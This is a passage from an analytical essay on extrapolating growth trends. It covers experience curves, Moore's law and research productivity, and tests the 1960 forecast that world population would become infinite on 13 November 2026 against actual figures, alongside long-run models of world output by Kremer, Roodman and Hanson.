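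Wright's narrow win is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used the true production figures for the future years. Wright's law predicts the cost at a given level of production, so a real forecaster would have to predict production too. Lafond and colleagues also used the true future production figures in their test on 51 products, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's. They note that an earlier study, by Alberth in 2008, had found Wright's law vastly superior.

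The alternatives did worse. Goddard's law, in which cost depends on annual production rather than total production to date, gave poorer short-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that learning matters as well as economies of scale. A law by the economist William Nordhaus that combines production and time fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When two variables move together, a formula containing both can fit past data even if the weight on each is wrong.

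How far ahead can anyone trust such a trend? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a trend with random yearly shocks that never wear off. If V is the typical size of a shock to the logarithm of the cost, h the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the average squared error is roughly

V²(h + h²/m).

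The h term comes from new shocks accumulating. The h²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, which throws the forecast off more the further ahead it extends. With m = 5, the typical forecast error is 1.1 times V after one year, 3.2 times V after five years and 10 times V after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, each based on only five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. For solar modules, which had 33 years of usable data, they predicted that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

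Their data also show that faster technologies are less predictable. The typical yearly shock was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. A technology improving at a rate of 0.1 a year has shocks of about 0.1, while one improving at 0.5 has shocks of about 0.4. If that relation held for much faster progress, forecasts for a given calendar year would get worse as a singular date approached, when they would matter more.

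Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost had gone up. Coal cost about as much after inflation as it had in 1890. The good forecasting record therefore applies to technologies that had already shown a clear downward trend, and predicting which technologies will improve is harder.

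Forecasts have erred in both directions. At horizons beyond 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 comparison for six energy technologies in which forecasts from expert judgment, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. The review also describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within the range they had predicted.

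These are good results for ordinary growth, but none of them tests what happens when production itself speeds up enormously.

### A century of faster computing

Computing is the most likely place to find faster-than-exponential improvement. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and the analysis uses only record-setting technologies, starting with mechanical calculators and punch cards.

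The authors could reject exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, in all six cases. A hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks linearly to zero, fitted much better. Each fitted hyperbola had its own singular date, but the uncertainties were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

Nagy and colleagues then tried two other curves. One was a broken exponential, made of two exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it. The other was Kurzweil's double exponential, whose growth rate grows exponentially but which stays finite at every date. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, the broken exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six cases, and the double exponential lost to the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve fits best. They were wary of the broken exponential because a curve that allows one break gives no reason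 to expect there won't be another.

A century of data shows acceleration but not a singularity. Nordhaus found one large break in computer speeds around the Second World War, when electronics replaced mechanical calculation. If most of the acceleration came from a few such changes, growth within any one technology could have been exponential, or even slowing, while overall growth sped up. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

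The trend has slowed within silicon chips. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip at first doubled every year, then every 18 months, and later every two years. The paper relates this to S-shaped curves, in which growth slows as a technology matures.

The recent trend depends heavily on what counts as computing. Between NVIDIA's Fermi chips and its B200, arithmetic per watt doubled about every 3.7 years at 32-bit precision, or every 1.6 years counting the B200's 16-bit arithmetic instead. Both rates are slower than the 1.4-year doubling that Hall estimated for computing power per dollar in 2011, although energy is only part of the cost of computing. Farmer and Lafond mention the same difficulty with television sets, which improved so much that the price of one television can't be compared directly across decades.

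### Separating experience from time

Whether Wright's law would survive a sudden surge in production depends on whether production causes costs to fall. Data from periods of steady growth can't settle this, because if total production rises by the same percentage every year, no statistical method can separate the effect of producing more from the effect of time passing.

Even uneven production helps less than one would expect in telling the two laws apart, because adding up all past output smooths out the fluctuations. A formula derived by Lafond and colleagues shows that when production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of total production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of yearly production. The two laws give clearly different predictions only when output swings widely.

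There is also a problem of reverse causation, since lower prices make people buy more. Nordhaus built a simple model of the loop, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use to explain the difficulty. Suppose a 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%, demand would grow at the rate d even at constant prices, and costs would fall at the rate s even without more experience. Production then grows at the rate

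(sε + d)/(1 − bε).

A researcher who plots cost against total production will find an exponential trend in both and a neat Wright's law, even if b is zero and experience has no effect. Because of the denominator, the growth rate goes to infinity as bε approaches 1, and above 1 the loop reaches infinity at a finite date. If the transistor exponent of 0.85 were entirely due to experience, this would happen once a 1% price cut raised sales by more than about 1.2%, which seems a small response. Transistor production has nevertheless grown roughly exponentially, so either buyers respond less than that or some of the 0.85 comes from something other than experience.

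Finding out how much requires a period when production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used American military production in the Second World War. US defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, more or less regardless of price. Orders later levelled off and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labor needed per car kept falling anyway, roughly in line with the total number built.

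The study combined three data sets. For each, it related changes in cost to changes in total production and included a time trend to capture changes in cost that would have happened without the extra experience.

| Data | Number of series | Total production doubled about every | Fall in cost per doubling | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 3.4 months | 14% | 33% |
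| Unit costs of individual munitions | 523 | 9 months | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 20 months | 7% | 54% |

The first doubling time is probably too short, because those data leave out production before the series began. Even so, total production was doubling much faster than for solar modules, where doubling took a little over two years. When the authors analyzed the labor data without a time trend, they got a 20% fall per doubling, the same as Wright had found for airplanes before the war. When they included the trend, experience explained only part of the improvement. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside technological progress contributed "in roughly similar proportions".

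I'd treat the labor result as the strongest of the three.

The contract prices cover only seven series, and the effect of experience disappears from them once each branch is given its own time trend. "Experience" also covers everything that grows along with production, including research, so the study can't show that workers learned by doing. Individual products varied a lot too. In an earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, which is the opposite of what happened with Ford's armored car.

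The wartime result makes the experience curve a less reliable guide to costs when production surges. Suppose a product's cost normally falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but half of that fall is due to the passage of time. A sudden surge in production would then cut the cost by only about 11% per doubling. In the hyperbolic example, experience alone would lower the cost to 49, instead of 24, with one year left. The curve would seem to break even though the effect of experience had not changed.

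But the time trend reflects progress made outside the industry, such as better materials, machine tools and management, rather than the passage of time itself. That progress also took human work. It would continue at its old pace if only one industry surged, but it might speed up if machine researchers sped up every industry at once, as in Solomonoff's scenario.

### Each doubling takes more researchers

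Moore's law describes steady growth over time, but sustaining that growth has taken more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated the effective number of researchers by adding up the research spending of semiconductor companies and equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, so the percentage improvement per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, or by half every decade.

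The 18-fold increase depends on whose research is counted. Other industry-wide measures range from 8-fold to 26-fold, and counting Intel alone gives 347-fold. The Intel figure is so high mostly because the company was small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending. But even an 8-fold increase means that research productivity was far from constant.

To measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, Bloom and colleagues used the equation

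(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S,

where A is the level of technology, S the number of researchers and α a constant. The exponent β is the fishing-out effect. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth forever. If β is positive, steady exponential growth requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially too, at β times the growth rate of the technology.

The 2017 version put β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, where A is total factor productivity, the part of output that more labor and capital do not explain. Each doubling of chip density therefore takes about 15% more researchers than the one before, while each doubling of the economy's productivity takes more than ten times as many. Chips have the smaller β, even though their research productivity fell faster, because chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period with only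 an 18-fold increase in research effort. Productivity in the whole economy rose far less, although research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s.

Some areas fit the pattern less neatly. By one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive between 1969 and 2009. Cancer research saved more years of life per publication until the mid-1980s, and fewer after that. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results alongside evidence from other papers and broadly agrees that ideas are getting harder to find. The blog Nintil also agrees, and cites a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that extends the result beyond the United States.

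Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that total factor productivity should never be used to measure innovation. This is a serious objection to the economy-wide β of 3.4, but not to the chip figure, which is based on transistor counts. The chip figure depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea, and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If researchers added a fixed number of transistors per chip each year, their productivity would fall by this measure even though they were achieving as much as before.

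Extrapolating Moore's law requires an assumption about how fast the number of researchers will grow. The law held for decades because the semiconductor industry kept hiring researchers. Sahal's argument similarly explains it as a by-product of exponentially growing production. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the doubling time would have lengthened, and if it had grown much faster, the doubling time would have shortened. The exponential law would have failed in either case.

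The chip estimate can also be used to correct Solomonoff's second equation, which assumes that β is zero. Under that assumption, by the time his research community has grown a hundredfold, computing power per dollar has risen 8,700-fold and the cost of computing halves every two weeks. If β = 0.2 applies to computing power per dollar as it does to chip density, each researcher at that level of technology achieves only about a sixth as much, and the halving takes about three months. Whether fishing-out delays the infinity or prevents it depends on how strongly cheaper computing increases the number of researchers.

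## What happened to the forecast that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026?

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and nothing unusual happened to the total. The forecast that it would become infinite that day was made in 1960 and was surprisingly accurate for about three decades. Most other forecasts of infinite growth have dates that are still in the future, so this one is the best available test of how they fail.

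*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in the journal *Science*, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. It forecast that population would approach infinity in 2026 if growth continued as it had over the previous two millennia. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

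### Growth that speeds up with numbers

Suppose there are N people, and births minus deaths add a people per head each year. Then

dN/dt = aN.

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This gives the logistic curve, which flattens at a maximum size and fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

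Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people were different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate have to compete, and one animal's gain is mostly another's loss. People can form coalitions, and if everyone were closely enough connected, humanity would in effect be a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should be better at dealing with hazards and improving living conditions, so growth per head should rise with N. They wrote this as

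a = a0·N^(1/k),

where a0 and k are constants to be estimated from data. Putting it into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k).

The easiest way to solve this is to follow N^(−1/k) instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/k)·N^(−1/k − 1)·dN/dt, in which all the powers of N cancel and leave −a0/k. So N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line, and when it reaches zero, N is infinite. If that happens at t0, and τ is the time left until then,

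N = K/τ^k, with K = (k/a0)^k.

To estimate the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, though they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. The best fit was t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, or

N = 1.79 × 10^11/τ^0.99.

The root mean square error was about 7%. Since k is almost exactly 1, growth per head is nearly proportional to population, and total growth is nearly proportional to its square. *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) also describes world population with an equation based on the square.

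The paper contains two arithmetic slips, neither of which affects the fitted curve or the date. It gives the doubling time as 0.445τ, but its own formula, (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ, gives 0.50τ when k is 0.99. For 1960, the formula gives a doubling time of 34 years instead of 30. Population actually took 39 years to go from 3 to 6 billion. The printed value of a0 is also about 30% too high, apparently because someone forgot to take a root of K.

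Extending the curve backwards gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which isn't absurd. But it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors noticed this and treated it as a joke, but it shows that the equation's range is limited in both directions.

### Why a Friday?

The exact day was also a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The fitted value, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but the stated error of 5.5 years either way covers about 4,000 days, from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

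Some people repeated the date as a serious prediction. According to The Press' *'Doomsday'* (1966), the scientist Robert White-Stevens announced in London that there would be "standing room only" on 13 November 2026, when population would reach 50 billion. He put this at 10,000 people per square mile of land. The land area in the 1960 paper gives about 950, so his figure was about ten times too high.

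Under the formula, people would have had room to stand until the final day. It gives 205 billion people at the start of 2026, or about 3,900 per square mile, which is less crowded than many cities. The density doesn't reach one person per square meter of land until about eleven hours before the population becomes infinite.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, given the formula and the population figures of their own times. The paper did not include the calculations. Having the formula is also a large advantage, since nobody in Charlemagne's position would have had reason to choose a hyperbola over the many other curves that rise slowly.

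They also argued that they needed to extrapolate only 68 years beyond their last data point, or about 4% of 1,958 years. That percentage is misleading because a hyperbola grows much faster near its end. On their curve, population grows 28-fold between the time of Christ and 1958, and then 76-fold between 1958 and the start of 2026.

### The forecast against the counts

The table gives the formula's value at the start of each year, next to the actual population rounded from United Nations estimates.

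| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 10% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 | None |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 25 times too high |

For more than thirty years, the real population was ahead of the forecast curve, which leads to infinity. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups to the forecast. In *Science*, James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) put the population at about 5 billion that April, 300 million more than the formula gives.

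Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern puts the turning point at about 1993. The choice of population series could explain this small discrepancy.

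The growth rates do not fit the claim that the formula worked until 1993 and then failed. WORLD's *Wrong again* gives the years in which population passed each billion, from which we can calculate the average growth in between.

| Period | Population | Actual growth per year | Growth per year in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
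| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 billion | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The formula predicts that growth will keep getting faster, but this had stopped being true by the 1970s. The totals still matched the forecast closely because population had risen above the curve in the 1960s, and the curve took two decades to catch up. The two agreed perfectly in 1993 because that is when the curve overtook the real population. In 1987, someone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was very accurate, even though the growth rate was falling instead of rising.

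The formula's thirty years of agreement with actual population were also weak evidence that growth was hyperbolic rather than exponential. The population it predicted doubled only once between 1960 and 1993, and an exponential can match a hyperbola quite well over one doubling.

Other forecasts of the time were much closer for 2026, with errors far smaller than a factor of 25. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, calculated that 4 billion people would become about 15 billion by 2050 if growth continued at its then-current rate. This implies about 9.7 billion in 2026, which is 17% too high. Frejka (1973), in *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population*, expected population to level off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. That was too low, since the population has almost reached that level already and is still growing.

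Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) describes a study in which world population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years but would probably never double again, whereas the hyperbola predicted that it would double by 2012.

### Was population growth ever hyperbolic?

Besides failing after 1993, the hyperbola describes only about three centuries of earlier population growth. Yakovenko (2025) found this in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023.

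Until about 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially and took about 2,800 years to increase by a factor of 2.7. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, following

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

Growth is exponential when N is small, because the first term dominates, and hyperbolic when N is large, because the second does. The same equation also fits the period after 1700, but only with new constants, and growth became roughly four times as fast around that time. The equation predicts an infinite population in the year 3130 with the old constants and in 2030 with the new ones, which is close to the 2026 date forecast in 1960.

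If Yakovenko is right, a forecaster with perfect data up to 1690 would have calculated a date around 3130, eleven centuries too late. This undermines the claim about Charlemagne, and Elizabeth I would have done no better. The early data in the 1960 paper must also have been misleading, because the paper's formula gives 95 million people at the time of Christ, while Yakovenko's curve gives about 190 million. The two curves don't meet until about 1700, at just under 600 million.

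Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. His evidence is that between 1700 and 2000, the concentration of atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. Carbon dioxide therefore followed a hyperbola too. Half of the increase in carbon dioxide between 1700 and 2023 came after 1987.

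He explains this with a feedback loop in which fossil fuels let the population grow faster, and a larger population extracts more fossil fuels. In his equations, each quantity grows at a percentage rate set by the other, which is enough to make both infinite by a specific date. This is plausible, but we can't tell from two curves rising together for three centuries which one drives the other, or whether something else, such as the growth of knowledge, drives both. The straight line also stopped fitting after 2000, when population growth slowed and carbon dioxide kept climbing.

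Yakovenko's hyperbola fits the data after 1700 less closely than it appears to on his main chart. The chart plots 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, and the data lie close to that line. But plotting the data this way makes errors at large populations look small. With his constants, the plain hyperbola gives 3.5 billion people in 1960 and 8.5 billion in 2000, when the actual populations were 3.0 and 6.1 billion. He places the departure from the hyperbola after 2000, but on these numbers it was well under way before then.

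Even with good data, the singular date is hard to pin down, because a later date with a steeper curve can fit almost as well. Yakovenko cites an analysis by Johansen and Sornette that used data up to 2000 and tried three dates. The best k was 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well, but a curve with those values that passes through 3 billion in 1960 reaches only about 4.5 billion in 2000, well below the actual population. Still, the range of acceptable dates is clearly wider than the 1960 paper's margin of 5.5 years either way, which was calculated assuming that the hyperbola was the right curve.

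Yakovenko then makes his own forecast by replacing τ in the formula with √(τ² + 32²). This hardly changes the result when τ is large, but it keeps the population finite when τ reaches zero. The new curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko justifies the cutoff by arguing, reasonably, that the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola can't become much shorter than a human life. But this doesn't determine whether the population then levels off, keeps growing slowly or declines. His formula produces a decline that mirrors the previous rise because τ² is the same on both sides of the singular date, and there are no data from after that date to support it.

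His forecast already looks too low. Selecciones (2026) reported in February 2026 that population had passed 8.3 billion on United Nations figures, which is above the maximum he predicted for 2030. He fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so the gap is smaller than it seems. But his curve has growth slowing to about 30 million people a year by 2026, and the real figure is about 70 million. He also predicts that annual carbon dioxide emissions will peak in 2030, but this isn't independent support for the date, because he took 2030 from the population fit and used it to set the carbon dioxide curve.

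### Why the growth slowed down

People had fewer children, as part of a pattern that demographers call the demographic transition. In a poor society, birth rates and death rates are both high, so population grows slowly. Better food, sanitation and medicine lower the death rate first, and population grows fast. Some decades later the birth rate falls as well, and growth slows or stops.

The world population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level (Mapping Ignorance). Two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep a population constant in the long run (Nater, 2026, *Experts*).

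The 1960 equation includes none of this. It combines births and deaths into a single number, a, which depends only on the size of the population. This did little harm while death rates were falling, because a was rising for a reason related to human cooperation. But death rates cannot fall below zero. In the early 1960s there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, population could have grown by only 3.5% a year. The formula's growth rate passes 3.5% in 1998. By 2020 it is 14%, which would require about four times the birth rate of the 1960s even with no deaths.

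So the hyperbola would have failed around the end of the century even if people had kept wanting as many children as before, but the demographic transition made it fail earlier.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but the last part of the paper is about lowering the birth rate. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant, and calculates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. That is close to what happened, but the methods the paper mentions are legislation and heavy taxes on large families. China did use coercion on a huge scale, but birth rates also fell in many countries that did not.

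People still disagree about how seriously to take the paper. In a 2026 retrospective in *Science*, Javier Birchenall discussed its modeling innovations, early successes and eventual failure. Luis Rocha replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that this account misses the joke. Rocha, who had talked about the paper with von Foerster, says it aimed to show that a model of unchanging growth was hopeless and that humanity should act before finite resources forced it to. On this view, the larger lesson is that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

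After going through von Foerster's papers, MacEachern (2026) is less sure in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* planned to print, and had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke too.

The same archive holds a letter with a better forecast than the equation's. In November 1960 a housewife from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age, and she described other women whose doctors and laws had left them no choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said. Birth control was only one of the reasons birth rates fell, but she had identified a cause that could not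 be seen in world population totals.

Rocha may well be right about von Foerster's intentions, but this reading credits the paper with more insight than its equation contains. A forecast that holds only "if it grows as it has grown" cannot be refuted, and it is useful only to someone who can tell when the condition will stop holding. The 24 estimates could not help with this because they included no period of falling birth rates worldwide. Fitting them more closely would not have fixed that.

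Relevant evidence was available in 1960 in the records of individual countries. French birth rates had been falling since around the end of the eighteenth century, and most of western Europe had followed by the 1930s. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" used world totals because these partly remove the effects of migration and local fluctuations. That was sensible for fitting a smooth curve, but it hid the countries where the demographic transition had already happened.

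## Does the long record of output and invention point to a date?

People can only have children so fast, but the amount each person can produce has no obvious limit, so economic output could have kept heading toward infinity after population growth slowed. Several researchers have fitted curves to estimates of world output that go back thousands or even millions of years, and the dates when those curves reach infinity range from 1972 to 2060. Growth clearly sped up over the long run, but these dates are much less reliable.

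### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration by the fact that inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. A larger population has more people who are clever or lucky enough to invent something, and everyone else can copy them. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas.

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, total output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each additional farmer adds less than the one before. Kremer assumed that whenever output per person is above subsistence level, population grows until output per person falls back to that level. If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people, with output per person unchanged.

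He also assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at the percentage rate g·p, where g is a constant. Population then grows at the rate

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1 − α).

This is proportional to population, which gives a hyperbola with k = 1, almost exactly the curve in the 1960 population forecast.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table shows some of his data. If growth were exactly proportional to population, every number in the last column would be the same.

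| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
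| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

From AD 1 onwards the last column stays between 0.3% and 0.7%, which is impressive given that population grew 26-fold. (The table leaves out several periods of war and plague in which population stagnated or fell.) The earlier numbers are larger and vary more, but they barely affect the regression, because early growth was so slow that even a tenfold error is tiny in absolute terms. The 92% therefore mostly reflects the last few centuries. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%.

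Kremer's other test doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions started with similar technology but very different amounts of land, and so presumably very different populations. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of their land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World, Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer put the odds of the four regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

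This is decent evidence that size matters, but not that growth is proportional to population. There are only four regions, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the Old World might have developed the most advanced technology even if the number of inventors had made no difference. Population density also follows the regions' order of size less closely than technology does. The Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, but estimates for Tasmania range from 0.018 to 0.074, so Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia.

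The simple model also assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Kremer considered a more general version, in which growth varies as population to the power 1 − (1 − α)β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With α = 2/3 and β = 1, the power is 2/3 and growth is still hyperbolic. With β = 3.1, the figure for the American economy in Bloom and colleagues' 2020 paper, the power is slightly negative and growth doesn't accelerate. If β stays at 3.1 but land's share of output, 1 − α, is a tenth instead of a third, the power rises to 0.69. So whether Kremer's mechanism produces a hyperbola depends on α and β, and nobody knows either number for most of history.

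### A single hyperbola

World output is probably a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population, but there are no independent records of it for most of history. DeLong (1998) extended the estimates back to one million BC by calculating output per person from the growth rate of population. His ancient output figures are therefore derived mostly from population figures.

The most careful statistical treatment is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, who was then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In his model, the growth rate of world output has three parts: a term s·Y^B that rises with output Y, where s is a constant; a second constant that allows for decay; and a random shock. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, output can reach infinity in finite time, and without the decay and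 the shocks it would follow a hyperbola with k = 1/B.

Roodman fitted the model to data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated that B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. When he fitted the same model to population, B was also about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03. A lower B changes how steep the curve is, but the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

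Shocks in the model accumulate, so a plague that delays one invention also delays everything that depends on it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the model, shows 20 simulated histories that all start from the output of 10,000 BC. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one of them, but in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. Nobody should be that sure about the world economy, and both this probability and the 95% range assume that the model has the right form.

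Roodman also tested the model's form by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data, simulating what could follow and checking where the real figure fell among the simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit included the start of the Industrial Revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. Three very high results in a row followed by a run of low ones suggest that growth really did change in the nineteenth century and again in the twentieth.

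The recent shortfall has grown since he published. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a singular date of 2047, output rises by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026 and is growing at more than 8% a year by 2026. The World Bank's *Most of the developing world is turning into a development-free zone* forecasts average growth of 2.5% a year in the 2020s, the slowest of any decade since the 1960s. At that rate, output rises by less than a fifth in seven years.

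### A sequence of phases

The economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. His preferred fit in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) has the following phases. The first describes the growth of animal brains, which he included for comparison.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
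| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks far too late because the fit makes the transition from farming to industry very gradual. When Hanson instead used a sum of exponentials, industry had a doubling time of 15 years and took over in 1903. But he then needed an extra phase, starting in 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, that had no obvious interpretation.

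His curve had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. It fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. It has also predicted later growth poorly. In 2020 the world should have been halfway through the change from farming to industry, with growth halfway between the two rates, at 5% to 6% a year. The simpler version of the curve gives a little under 5%. Actual growth has been about half of either prediction.

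Hanson also estimated that if a further phase sped up growth by as much as the earlier transitions did, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. He was less able to say when this phase would start. Depending on which earlier phase the industrial one resembles, the simpler version gives start dates of 1963, 2032 or 2066, and his preferred version gives 1976 or 1996. Two or three earlier transitions are too few to estimate a date.

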